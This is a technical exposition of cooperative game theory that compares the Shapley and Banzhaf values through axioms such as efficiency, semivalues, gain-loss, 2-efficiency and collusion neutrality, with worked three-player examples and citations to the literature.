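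The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, exists whenever there are imputations. A coalition's excess, $v(S)-x(S)$, is the amount by which its members' total payoff falls short of its worth. The nucleolus is the imputation that minimises the largest excess, then the second largest, and so on. In the majority game it gives each player 1/3, which leaves each pair with an excess of 1/3. Paying every player an extra $c$ would lower each pair's excess by $2c$. Without efficiency, $c$ could grow without limit, so the minimisation would have no solution. The prenucleolus drops the requirement that each player get at least what they could get alone, but it still needs efficiency.

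Stability is thus a reason for efficiency, but an awkward one for the Shapley value. If waste is unacceptable because the grand coalition would object to it, then the Shapley value's combined payoff of 5/6 to players 1 and 2 in the glove market is also unacceptable, because those two players would object. This problem doesn't arise in convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows, because the Shapley value is always in the core of such games. In other games, anyone who requires the Shapley value to be efficient but not to satisfy the other core inequalities needs an argument that applies only to the grand coalition.

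### Quasi-cores

Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed weaker versions of the core in 1966. Their strong ε-core lowers every coalition's demand by a fixed amount ε, and their weak ε-core lowers it by ε for each member. In the majority game, an equal division gives each pair 2/3 instead of 1, so the strong ε-core is non-empty when $\varepsilon \ge 1/3$ and the weak ε-core when $\varepsilon \ge 1/6$. Both keep the equation $x(N)=v(N)$. Dragan's *On Quasi-cores, the Shapley Value and the Semivalues* generalises them to quasi-cores, in which each coalition demands its worth multiplied by its own factor. The grand coalition's factor is 1, so quasi-cores also keep this equation.

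Dragan wants to connect quasi-cores with semivalues, the values that Dubey and colleagues obtained by dropping efficiency. A semivalue whose payoffs don't sum to $v(N)$ cannot lie in any quasi-core, so Dragan first corrects the total by adding the same amount to every player's payoff, then checks whether the result is in the core. This allows a coalition's original payoffs to fall short of its worth by up to the correction times the number of its members, which is the condition of the weak ε-core when the correction is positive. With three players, the Banzhaf and Shapley values differ only in how much of the grand coalition's dividend they include, and both divide that amount equally. The corrected Banzhaf value is then the Shapley value, so the test only shows whether the Shapley value is in the core.

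In earlier work, Dragan and Juan Enrique Martinez-Legaz changed the game instead of the payoffs. In their "power game", a coalition is worth the sum of the semivalues its members would have if they played without the others. For the Banzhaf value and the majority game, this makes each pair worth 1 and the grand coalition worth 3/2, so the payoffs of 1/2 each lie in the core of the power game. These payoffs add up to the grand coalition's worth because the power game defines that worth as their sum.

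### The semivalues

Dubey and colleagues kept four axioms when they gave up efficiency:

- Linearity: the value of a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their values.
- Symmetry: renaming the players only renames the payoffs.
- Monotonicity: if a larger coalition is never worth less than a smaller one, no player receives a negative amount.
- Projection: in an additive game, where every coalition is worth the sum of its members' stand-alone worths, each player receives the stand-alone worth.

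Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 1981, covers games with any finite number of players from an infinite supply. It states that every value with these properties has the form

$$\psi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),\qquad p_s=\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}\,d\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is a probability measure on the interval from 0 to 1. Each measure gives one semivalue, and different measures give different ones. To compute a semivalue, draw a probability $t$ from $\xi$, let each of the other players be present with probability $t$, and take player $i$'s expected marginal contribution.

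The Shapley value belongs to the uniform measure and the Banzhaf value to the measure that always picks $t=1/2$. The measures that always pick 0 or 1 also give familiar quantities, a player's stand-alone worth and the player's contribution to the coalition of everybody else. The sum of a semivalue's payoffs is the average slope of the expected-worth curve $g$, weighted by $\xi$, which gives these totals for the two small games:

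| Measure | Player $i$ receives | Total, unanimity | Total, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $t=0$ | $v(\{i\})$ | 0 | 0 |
| Always $t=1/2$ | Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Always $t=1$ | $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$ | 3 | 0 |
| Uniform | Shapley value | 1 | 1 |

The measure appears in the theorem because the value has to apply to player sets of every size. If the player set is fixed, any non-negative weights $p_0,\dots,p_{n-1}$ will do, provided that the probabilities of all the coalitions a player can join sum to 1. But adding a null player to the game must leave the other players' payoffs unchanged. A coalition of $s$ original players can form with or without the null player, so each old weight $p_s$ must be the sum of the new weights for coalitions of $s$ and $s+1$ players.

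One of the two proofs treats the players other than $i$ as an infinite sequence, each present or absent, in which the probability of any pattern depends only on how many are present. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, every such sequence is a mixture of coin tosses, which means it can be produced by picking a coin with a random bias and tossing it once for each player. The measure $\xi$ is the distribution of that bias. Some rules that work for a fixed number of players cannot be produced this way. For example, with three players, a player could always join exactly one of the other two, but no mixture of coin tosses makes that certain.

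Semivalues need not be efficient, but the projection axiom still ensures that their payoffs sum to $v(N)$ in additive games. This fixes their scale. Without the axiom, half the Shapley value would also be a semivalue.

The Shapley value is the only semivalue that is efficient in all games, and unanimity games suffice to prove this. If $T$ has $a$ members, the payoffs in $u_T$ under the semivalue with distribution $\xi$ on $[0,1]$ sum to $a\int t^{a-1}d\xi(t)$. Efficiency requires this sum to be 1, so the average of $t^{a-1}$ must be $1/a$ for every $a$. These are the moments of the uniform distribution, and a distribution on $[0,1]$ is determined by its moments, so $\xi$ must be uniform, which gives the Shapley value.

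Dubey and colleagues also determined which semivalues are continuous, and their result explains why the Banzhaf total can grow without limit. If adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, the curve $g$ never falls, and its average slope is $v(N)$. If $\xi$ also has a density that never exceeds some number $K$, the total payoff, which is the weighted average slope, cannot exceed $K\,v(N)$. For example, if $t$ is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, the density there is 2 and the payoffs never total more than $2v(N)$. The Banzhaf value puts all its weight on one point and has no density, so no such bound exists. In simple majority games, the slope at that point grows without limit as players are added.

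### Consistent expectations

*Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) interprets the measure $\xi$ in a way that makes efficiency a condition on players' beliefs. Each player has a position between 0 and 1 and joins the players at lower positions. When player $i$ computes a semivalue, the others' positions are drawn uniformly, but player $i$'s own position is drawn from $\xi$. Under the uniform measure, player $i$'s position is drawn in the same way as everyone else's. Under the Banzhaf value, each player expects to be at exactly 1/2 while the others are spread uniformly over the interval. Any one player may be right about this, but they can't all be. Weber proves that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose payoffs total 1 in every voting game and describes it as the only one that arises from consistent expectations.

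Weber's charge of inconsistency is convincing if the numbers are forecasts about a single process in which players join one after another. It does not show that the Banzhaf value is incoherent, because a different process, in which every player tosses a fair coin, yields all the Banzhaf values at once. In that process several players can be pivotal, or none can. The charge therefore depends on the assumption that exactly one player can be pivotal.

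In *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), Weber is more permissive about efficiency. He argues that when players assess their own positions, perhaps with private information, there is no reason why their assessments should sum to the worth of the grand coalition.

### When expected contributions add up

The same chapter contains the general conditions for efficiency. They apply to probabilistic values, which let each player $i$ have a separate probability $p^i_S$ of joining each coalition $S$ of the others. A probabilistic value is efficient if and only if

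$$\sum_{i\in N}p^i_{N\setminus\{i\}}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i\in S}p^i_{S\setminus\{i\}}=\sum_{j\notin S}p^j_S$$

for every coalition $S$ other than the empty one and $N$. Martino (2020), in *Efficiency Axioms for simplicial complexes*, proves this by counting how often each worth enters the sum, as for the Banzhaf total. To see why the second condition is necessary, raise the worth of a single coalition $S$ by 1 and leave the rest of the game alone. Each member of $S$ gains $p^i_{S\setminus\{i\}}$, and each outsider $j$ loses $p^j_S$. Since $v(N)$ has not changed, the gains and losses must cancel.

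The conditions describe a flow through a network in which each coalition is a junction and a pipe from $S$ to $S\cup\{i\}$ carries the amount $p^i_S$ for each player $i$ outside $S$. Efficiency means that inflow equals outflow at every junction between the empty coalition and the grand coalition $N$, and that one unit arrives at $N$. Such a flow can be split into routes from the empty coalition to $N$. Each route adds one player at a time, so it is an order of arrival, and the amount on the route is the probability of that order. This yields another theorem of Weber's, that a probabilistic value is efficient if and only if it averages marginal contributions over random orders of the players. The orders need not be equally likely, so a rule under which the players always arrive by seniority is also efficient. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates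 the theorem for the attribution of a prediction to its inputs.

If the rule treats the players alike, the probability of joining a coalition depends only on its size. Let $p(t)$ be the probability of joining one particular coalition of $t$ others. For a coalition with $t$ members, Weber's conditions become

$$n\,p(n-1)=1,\qquad t\,p(t-1)=(n-t)\,p(t)\quad\text{for } t=1,\dots,n-1.$$

The first equation gives $p(n-1)=1/n$, and the second determines the remaining weights one by one, from the largest coalition down:

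$$p(n-2)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)},\qquad p(n-3)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)},\qquad\dots,\qquad p(t)=\frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}.$$

These are the Shapley weights. With four players, the weight is 1/4 for joining the other three or the empty coalition, and 1/12 for joining each single player or pair. Each step determines the weights uniquely, so efficiency and equal treatment leave exactly one probabilistic value.

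The Banzhaf value has $p(t)=1/2^{n-1}$ for every $t$. The first equation then becomes $n=2^{n-1}$, which holds only for one or two players. The second becomes $t=n-t$, which must hold for every $t$ from 1 to $n-1$ but fails at $t=1$ when there are three players. Choosing another constant would not help, because the constant cancels from the second equation. Small coalitions send out more flow than they take in, and large ones send out less. With three players, each pipe carries 1/4, so a single player's junction takes in 1/4 and sends out 2/4, a pair's junction takes in 2/4 and sends out 1/4, and only 3/4 reaches the grand coalition.

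Martino is interested in games where some coalitions cannot form, for example because two parties refuse to work together. The grand coalition may then be impossible, leaving no $v(N)$ for the players' payoffs to sum to. One substitute from the literature is a weighted average of the worths of the largest coalitions that can form. Martino allows any weighted sum of worths as the target and shows that the only change to the flow conditions is that the difference between inflow and outflow at each coalition must equal the coalition's weight in the target. The mathematics works equally well for every target, so the choice of $v(N)$ must be justified by the interpretation of the game. Martino remarks that requiring a value to be neither "optimistic" nor "pessimistic" about the total might be artificial.

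### Gain-loss in place of efficiency

The best-known attempt to derive the Shapley value from an axiom weaker than efficiency concerns voting games, in which every coalition either wins or loses. The Shapley value of a voting game is usually called the Shapley-Shubik index. In *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* (2011), Einy and Haimanko point out that requiring the players' power to sum to 1 is harmless when comparing players in the same game, but may distort comparisons of a player's power between two games. They replace efficiency with the gain-loss axiom: if a player has more power in one voting game than in another, some other player must have less. The axiom does not specify which player has less power or how much less.

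The other three axioms are standard. Symmetry and the dummy player axiom are as before. Dubey's transfer axiom replaces additivity, because the sum of two voting games is not a voting game. It requires that if the same coalitions change from losing to winning in two games, each player's power changes by the same amount in both. Einy and Haimanko prove that only the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies all four axioms.

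The proof needs gain-loss only for quota games, in which a coalition wins if it has more than $s$ members. By symmetry, all players have equal power in such a game. If their power were higher under one quota than under another, everybody would gain and nobody would lose, which gain-loss rules out, so power must be the same under every quota. Symmetry, transfer and the null player property already imply that power is a sum of marginal contributions with weights $p(s)$ that depend on coalition size. In a quota game, a player is pivotal only when joining exactly $s$ others, and there are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ such coalitions, so the player's power is $\binom{n-1}{s}p(s)$. This product is therefore the same for all $s$, so every coalition size has the same total weight, and the power index is the Shapley value up to a constant factor. The dummy player axiom sets the factor to 1 by giving a dictator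 a power of 1.

The Banzhaf value violates the gain-loss axiom in the smallest possible case. When a committee of three changes from unanimity to majority rule, each member's Banzhaf value rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so no one loses.

The gain-loss axiom does not imply efficiency, even when combined with the dummy player axiom. Casajus (2012), in *The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity*, constructs an index that satisfies both axioms but whose total is 1 in some games and 1/2 in others. It gives a dictator 1 and, in every voting game without a dictator, gives each player half their Shapley value. But gain-loss, like efficiency, assumes that power is a fixed stock for which the players compete. Someone who measures power by the chance of being pivotal has no reason to accept this, since majority rule makes each of the three members pivotal more often than unanimity does. For them,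 the theorem moves the disagreement from efficiency to gain-loss. The same is true of an older condition by Blair and McLean, which requires a player to be indifferent between all quotas. Einy and Haimanko show that this condition is sufficient for their proof.

### Gain-loss outside voting games

All voting games have $v(N)=1$, so the gain-loss axiom does not need to mention $v(N)$. In other games, everyone can gain when the grand coalition becomes more productive, so even the Shapley value violates the axiom as it stands. The general version therefore applies only to pairs of games with the same $v(N)$. Einy and Haimanko admit that this condition makes the axiom much less attractive as a weaker substitute for efficiency. Casajus adds that the version for voting games looks better only if one forgets that voting games meet the condition by definition.

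Casajus gives a short proof that the general version, together with additivity, equal treatment and the dummy player axiom, characterizes the Shapley value. Suppose three players produce 12 together and nothing in smaller groups. In an additive game where each of them produces 4 alone, the dummy player axiom gives each player 4. In the original game, equal treatment gives them all the same amount. If that amount were more than 4, everyone would gain relative to the additive game, and if it were less, everyone would lose. Both games have a total of 12, so the general version rules out both cases, and each player receives 4. The same comparison works for every unanimity game and every amount, and additivity extends the result to all games.

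Efficiency returns here in two steps. The dummy player axiom makes the payoffs add up to $v(N)$ in additive games, and for each possible $v(N)$ there is an additive game with that total. The gain-loss axiom then extends the correct total to games in which cooperation matters. The Banzhaf value satisfies the first axiom but violates the second, since it gives the three players only 3 each in the original game.

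Casajus's main theorem also drops additivity, replacing both it and equal treatment with differential marginality, which says that the difference between two players' payoffs depends only on the differences between their marginal contributions. This axiom, the dummy player axiom and gain-loss determine the Shapley value on the class of all games. None of the three is redundant, since equal division violates only the dummy player axiom, the prenucleolus only differential marginality, and the Banzhaf value only gain-loss. Gain-loss is therefore the only axiom in this list that separates the Banzhaf value from the Shapley value, as efficiency is in Shapley's list. The theorem does not hold for voting games, where the index that halves every player's Shapley value except a dictator's also satisfies all three axioms.

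### A balance for each coalition

Valenciano and Laruelle (2000), in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, characterize both indices by axioms about collective decisions, and the two lists differ in only one axiom. Einy and Haimanko describe the Shapley-Shubik version of that axiom. It applies when a winning coalition needs every one of its members to win, and the rules are changed so that it no longer wins. The total power its members lose must then equal the total power the other players gain.

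Suppose players 1 and 2 can no longer win as a pair in the three-player majority game. Player 3 becomes indispensable, and the game is now the glove market in which player 3 owns the left glove. The Shapley values change from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so players 1 and 2 lose 1/3 between them and player 3 gains 1/3. The Banzhaf values change from 1/2 each to 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Under the Banzhaf value, players 1 and 2 each lose as much as player 3 gains, so the total falls.

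This axiom is much closer to efficiency than gain-loss is. Einy and Haimanko observe that it makes total power the same in all voting games, because one can turn any such game into any other by adding or removing winning coalitions one at a time. In terms of the flow, the axiom is Weber's second condition at the coalition that stops winning, with the members' losses as the inflow and the outsiders' gains as the outflow. It leaves open only the amount that reaches the grand coalition, which Valenciano and Laruelle settle with separate axioms that fix the zero and the unit of the scale. The axiom may well be easier to judge than efficiency, since it concerns one small change in the rules, but accepting it means accepting a constant total. Alvin Roth's 1977 substitute, an assumption about a player's attitude to strategic risk, is just as direct, because it fixes a member's value in $u_T$ at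 $1/|T|$.

*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) keeps efficiency and weakens the transfer axiom instead. A coalition wins in the dual of a voting game if the remaining players cannot win without it, so the dual describes the power to block. For example, if three players must decide unanimously, any one of them can block the decision, so any one of them wins in the dual. Abe's self-duality axiom requires each player to have the same power in a game and in its dual. Given this axiom, the transfer axiom is needed only for games without a veto player. Every other voting game either has a dictator or is the dual of a game without a veto player, and in the second case self-duality extends the transfer property to it.

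Abe shows that efficiency cannot be dropped from this list by using half the Shapley-Shubik index, which satisfies the other four axioms. The Banzhaf value is a less artificial example. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition S in the dual game equals the player's marginal contribution, in the original game, to the coalition of all other players outside S. The Banzhaf value weights these two coalitions equally, so it is self-dual. It also satisfies equal treatment, the null player axiom and transfer.

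## What does the Banzhaf value offer instead of efficiency?

When two players merge into one, the Banzhaf value gives the merged player exactly the sum of what the two received separately. This property is called 2-efficiency, and the Shapley value lacks it. Only the Banzhaf value satisfies both 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom, so 2-efficiency has the role in this characterization that efficiency has in Shapley's theorem. A related property, collusion neutrality, covers agreements between two players who both stay in the game. With three or more players, no value can satisfy both collusion neutrality and efficiency and still give null players 0.

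### Merging two players

Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, gave the first characterization of the Banzhaf value by what happens when two players merge. Player $j$ leaves the game and player $i$ acts for both. Coalitions without $i$ keep their worth, and a coalition with $i$ is now worth what it was worth with both:

$$v_{ij}(K)=\begin{cases}v(K\cup\{j\}) & \text{if } i\in K,\\ v(K) & \text{if } i\notin K.\end{cases}$$

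A value $\varphi$ is 2-efficient if $\varphi_i(v_{ij})=\varphi_i(v)+\varphi_j(v)$ for every game and every pair of players.

Suppose player 2 merges into player 1 in the two small games. Under unanimity, player 1 now holds two of the three keys to the safe, and players 1 and 3 still need each other. Under majority rule, player 1 has two of the three votes and decides alone.

| | Unanimity: before | Unanimity: after | Majority: before | Majority: after |
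|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, players 1 and 2 together | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf, player 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley, players 1 and 2 together | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley, player 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

The merger lowers the partners' combined Shapley value by 1/6 in the unanimity game and raises it by 1/3 in the majority game. Their combined Banzhaf value stays the same in both games, but player 3's Banzhaf value doubles in the unanimity game and falls to zero in the majority game.

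Efficiency can also be read as a condition on mergers. If a lone player always receives the worth of the one-player game, efficiency means that all the players together receive what a single player would get after they all merged. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus 2010) calls this "N-efficiency". The Banzhaf value fails it even though two players who merge get the same combined payoff as before, because a merger can change the payoffs of the other players. In the three-player unanimity game, each player gets 1/4. After two of them merge, the merged player and the third player get 1/2 each, so the total rises from 3/4 to 1. When these two merge, the remaining player gets 1.

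### Why the weights must be equal

Take any coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$. Player $i$ can join $S$ or $S\cup\{j\}$, and player $j$ can join $S$ or $S\cup\{i\}$. In the sum of these four marginal contributions, the worths of $S\cup\{i\}$ and $S\cup\{j\}$ cancel:

$$\begin{aligned}&\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)+\bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr)\\&+\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)+\bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr)=2\bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S)\bigr).\end{aligned}$$

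The Banzhaf value multiplies each contribution by $1/2^{n-1}$, so the difference on the right gets the weight $1/2^{n-2}$. This is the Banzhaf weight in a game with $n-1$ players, and the difference is the merged player's marginal contribution to $S$.

Let $p(s)$ be the weight given to joining a coalition of $s$ players. The cancellation works only if $p(s)=p(s+1)$ for every $s$, because the worth of $S\cup\{i\}$ enters the partners' joint payoff with weight $p(s)-p(s+1)$. This weight has to be zero, since no coalition contains $i$ without $j$ after the merger. But efficiency rules out equal weights when there are three or more players.

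Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) turn the equal weights into an axiom, strong transfer invariance. If one coalition loses some worth and another gains the same amount, the payoffs of players who belong to both coalitions must stay the same.

Dividends show when a merger pays under the Shapley value. If a coalition $T$ contains both partners, they receive $2/|T|$ of its dividend before the merger and $1/(|T|-1)$ afterwards. If it contains only one of them, the share doesn't change. The partners' joint Shapley payoff therefore changes by

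$$-\sum_{T\ni i,j}\frac{|T|-2}{|T|\,(|T|-1)}\,\Delta_v(T).$$

In the unanimity game this is $-\tfrac16\cdot1$, and in the majority game it is $-\tfrac16\cdot(-2)=\tfrac13$. So a merger lowers the partners' combined payoff when they produce gains jointly with third parties, and raises it when their contributions overlap. The partners' own joint dividend has no effect, because $|T|-2$ is 0 for a pair.

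If no coalition containing both partners has a nonzero dividend, the Shapley value is neutral towards the merger too. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, calls such partners disjointly productive, meaning that neither one's marginal contribution to a coalition depends on whether the other is in it. Besner proves that their merger also leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged.

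### Collusion with both players still in the game

Players can also act as one without either of them leaving. Collusion neutrality requires that the two players' joint payoff stay the same when they do. The literature distinguishes several agreements:

- In a proxy agreement, one partner acts for both and the other becomes a null player.
- In an association, or inclusive collusion, either partner can bring in the contributions of both.
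- In an exclusive collusion, neither partner contributes anything unless both are present.

The proxy agreement is closest to a merger. For a value that gives null players 0 and leaves everyone else's payoff alone when a null player departs, the two amount to the same thing. The other agreements produce different games. If players 1 and 2 form an association in the unanimity game, a coalition wins when it contains player 3 and at least one of them, as in the glove market with player 3 owning the left glove. This table gives the joint payoff of players 1 and 2:

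| Agreement between 1 and 2 | Unanimity: Shapley | Unanimity: Banzhaf | Majority: Shapley | Majority: Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Proxy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Association | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive collusion | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Haller (1994), in *Collusion properties of values*, studied proxy agreements and associations in majority voting. Under the Shapley value, a proxy agreement can weaken the partners when votes are weighted, but not when everyone has one vote, apart from trivial cases. In a committee of $n$ members with one vote each, two members start with a joint Shapley value of $2/n$. A proxy who casts both their votes is pivotal in two of the $n-1$ possible positions in the order of arrival, so the joint value rises to $2/(n-1)$. The exceptions are unanimity and rules under which one vote is enough, where the proxy is pivotal in only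 one position and the joint value falls to $1/(n-1)$.

An association weakens the partners in one-member-one-vote committees if the quorum is high enough. In a committee of nine, it raises their joint Shapley value from 2/9 to 1/4 if five votes are needed, but lowers it to 7/36 if six are needed. Haller found that neither agreement ever changes the sum of the two partners' Banzhaf values.

### From Lehrer's axioms to two

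Most familiar values agree on games with two players. Each player gets the stand-alone worth plus half the gain from cooperation, a property called standardness. Lehrer showed that the Banzhaf value is the only 2-efficient value with this property. The three-player games show how the larger payoffs follow. Merging any two players in the unanimity game leaves a two-player unanimity game, which pays each player 1/2. Every pair must therefore receive 1/2 in the original game:

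$$x_1+x_2=x_1+x_3=x_2+x_3=\tfrac12.$$

The only solution is 1/4 for each player. In the majority game, every pair must receive 1, so each player gets 1/2. Three-player payoffs determine four-player payoffs in the same way, and so on for larger games. The Shapley value gives the same payoffs as the Banzhaf value in two-player games, so it must violate 2-efficiency in some larger game.

Lehrer's main theorem uses additivity, symmetry, the dummy player axiom and a condition that looks weaker than 2-efficiency, namely that a merger must never lower the partners' joint payoff. Casajus explains why the inequality is enough. By additivity, reversing the sign of every worth in a game also reverses the sign of every payoff. Applying the condition to the reversed game therefore shows that a merger never raises the joint payoff in the original one.

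Nowak's *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (1997) replaced additivity with Young's marginality and kept symmetry, the dummy player axiom and 2-efficiency. In a 2012 journal article, Casajus showed that the dummy player axiom and 2-efficiency alone determine the Banzhaf value, which makes marginality and symmetry superfluous. This result also refuted Casajus's own earlier claim that a similar list had no redundant axioms.

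What everyone had overlooked is how much symmetry 2-efficiency contains. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the payoffs in the three-player unanimity game, without assuming that they are equal. If player 3 merges into player 1, players 1 and 2 are left in a two-player unanimity game in which player 1 gets $x_1+x_3$. If player 3 merges into player 2, the same game results, and player 2 gets $x_2+x_3$. Merging the remaining two leaves a lone player who is worth 1 and, as a dummy player, receives 1. Hence

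$$(x_1+x_3)+(x_2+x_3)=x_1+x_2+2x_3=1.$$

If we start with player 1 or player 2 instead, the factor 2 multiplies $x_1$ or $x_2$, respectively. Solving the three equations gives each player a payoff of 1/4. Casajus also proves that 2-efficiency alone implies anonymity, so each player keeps the same payoff when the players are renamed.

The theorem needs both axioms. A rule that always gives everyone 0 is 2-efficient but violates the dummy player axiom, while the Shapley value satisfies the dummy player axiom but is not 2-efficient. The theorem fails on the class of all voting games if that class includes games the grand coalition loses. A rule that gives the Banzhaf value when the grand coalition wins and 0 to everyone when it loses then also satisfies both axioms.

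### A dispute over the merged player's name

Lehrer wrote the merged player as $\{i,j\}$. Casajus treats this player as one of the two original players, who then acts for both, while Nowak treats it as a new player. *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus and Takeng, 2024) calls the difference a "mere technicality" but credits *Notes on a comment on 2-efficiency and the Banzhaf value* (Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro, 2012) with showing that it may matter.

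It matters to the proof above, in which two different mergers must produce the same game. With new names, one merger produces a game between $\{1,3\}$ and player 2, and the other a game between player 1 and $\{2,3\}$. The axioms then allow a rule that gives the whole gain from cooperation to the first player in any game between two original players and uses the Banzhaf value everywhere else. This rule satisfies both axioms because no merger produces a game between two original players, and only something like Nowak's symmetry axiom excludes it.

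Keeping the player set fixed avoids the question of names. *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2014) shows that, on a fixed set of players, the dummy player axiom and any one of several collusion properties characterize the Banzhaf value. The result fails for exactly two players, because the axioms then determine the sum of the payoffs but not how it is divided.

### Other substitutes for efficiency

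Dubey and Shapley's total power axiom requires the players' values to sum to the Banzhaf total. The 2-efficiency axiom doesn't specify a total, so readers can judge it without knowing which value it will produce.

Haimanko (2018), in *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index*, uses a still weaker axiom for voting games. It requires the combined power of any two players to equal the power of some single player in some game. 2-efficiency implies this because the merged player has that power, but Haimanko's axiom doesn't specify the player or the game. Together with transfer, symmetry, the dummy player axiom and a strengthened requirement of non-negative power, it still yields only the Banzhaf value.

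Dubey, Einy and Haimanko (2003), in *Compound Voting and the Banzhaf Power Index*, use the property that a voter's power in a two-tier vote should equal the voter's power within the district multiplied by the power of the district's delegate. Suppose voters 1 and 2 form a district whose delegate votes yes only if both do, and a motion needs the votes of this delegate and voter 3. The motion then passes only if all three voters vote yes. Under both the Banzhaf and Shapley values, voter 1 has a power of 1/2 in the district, and the delegate has a power of 1/2 in the upper tier. Voter 1's Banzhaf value in the whole game is the product, 1/4, but the Shapley value is 1/3.

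Casajus and Takeng measure one player's effect on another as the change in the other's payoff when the first player leaves the game. Their axiom of second-order 2-efficiency requires a merged player's effect on any third player to equal the sum of the two partners' separate effects on that player. In the three-player unanimity game, player 3's Banzhaf value falls from 1/4 to 0 if either player 1 or player 2 leaves. After players 1 and 2 merge, player 3 has 1/2 and loses all of it if the merged player leaves, which is the sum of the two separate losses of 1/4. The doubling of player 3's payoff is therefore consistent with the axiom, which doesn't prevent a merger from changing a third player's payoff.

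### Why no value can have both

Van den Brink proved in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (2012) that no value satisfies efficiency, collusion neutrality and the null player axiom. The three-player unanimity game, with payoffs $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ to the players, is enough to show this for proxy agreements.

1. Player 2 hands its role to player 1. Players 1 and 3 now have to agree, and player 2 is a null player and gets 0. By collusion neutrality, player 1 gets $a_1+a_2$.
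2. Player 2 hands its role to player 3 instead. The result is the same game. Players 2 and 3 together still get $a_2+a_3$, so efficiency leaves $a_1$ for player 1.
3. Player 1 cannot get two different amounts in one game, so $a_1+a_2=a_1$ and $a_2=0$.

The same argument applied to the other players gives $a_1=a_3=0$. But efficiency requires the three payoffs to sum to 1. If there are more than three players, we can let the extra players be null players, and the same proof works.

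Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, prove a version for associations. The three axioms force an even split in every unanimity game on two of the three players. Collusion neutrality then requires each pair in the three-player unanimity game to get 1/2. The three pairs' payoffs sum to 3/2 and count every player twice, so the total payoff is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32=\tfrac34$. This is the Banzhaf total, but efficiency requires a total of 1.

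If one partner leaves the game, the conflict arises without the null player axiom. Casajus showed that 2-efficiency implies anonymity, so under efficiency the players in a two-player unanimity game receive equal shares. Each pair in the three-player game must again receive 1/2, for a total of 3/4.

### Equal division and trees

Equal division avoids the impossibility by giving null players a share. In a three-player game each player gets $v(N)/3$, and two players who collude still get two thirds of $v(N)$ between them, because their agreement changes neither $v(N)$ nor the number of players. *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* (van den Brink, 2009) shows that no other symmetric value satisfies both efficiency and collusion neutrality. Requiring linearity instead of symmetry leaves only rules that divide $v(N)$ in proportions fixed in advance. All these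 rules ignore the worth of every coalition smaller than $N$. Equal division is also not 2-efficient, because if one partner leaves the game, only the other collects a share, and the pair's payoff drops from two thirds of $v(N)$ to one half.

The other way out is to restrict who can collude. Van den Brink uses a communication network in which only connected coalitions can cooperate and only neighbours can collude. The worth of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the worths of its connected parts. In the line 1–2–3, player 1 can hand its role to player 2 but not to player 3, so the two cases can no longer be compared as the proof requires. Player 2 can hand its role to either neighbour, but it does not become a null player because players 1 and 3 still need it to connect them.

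Solutions with all three properties then exist. In the economist Gabrielle Demange's hierarchical outcomes, one player is the root of the tree and the others arrive from the outer branches inwards, with the root last. Each player receives their marginal contribution on arrival, so the root gets everything in the unanimity game. The average tree solution averages these outcomes over all possible roots and gives each player 1/3 in that game.

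If player 1 now hands its role to player 2, the average tree solution gives the three players 0, 2/3 and 1/3, so players 1 and 2 still have 2/3 between them and player 3 is unaffected. Players 2 and 3 now contribute the same, but player 2 gets twice as much because a null player is linked to it. Cutting that link would change their payoffs to 1/2 each, even though the link no longer helps anyone produce anything. Van den Brink accepts this anomaly in order to combine efficiency with collusion neutrality. Applying either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf value to the network game avoids the anomaly, but the Shapley value violates collusion neutrality and the Banzhaf value violates efficiency.

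Park and Ju (2016), in *Hierarchical outcomes and collusion neutrality on networks*, prove that the three properties are compatible on a connected network if and only if the network is a tree, meaning that it has no cycles. However, the null player axiom has to take account of the network. Cho and Ju state a similar result for games in which the network limits collusion but not cooperation, and that result is too strong. For example, in the unanimity game on players 1 and 3 on the line 1–2–3, the hierarchical outcome with player 2 as the root gives the whole payoff of 1 to player 2, who contributes nothing to any coalition.

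### Is immunity to merging a matter of fairness?

Cho and Ju defend collusion neutrality as a protection against manipulation, and compare collusion in games to price cartels and bid rigging in auctions. This is a reason to want the property when designing an institution, but a rule can resist manipulation without being fair, since even a rule that pays everyone nothing is 2-efficient.

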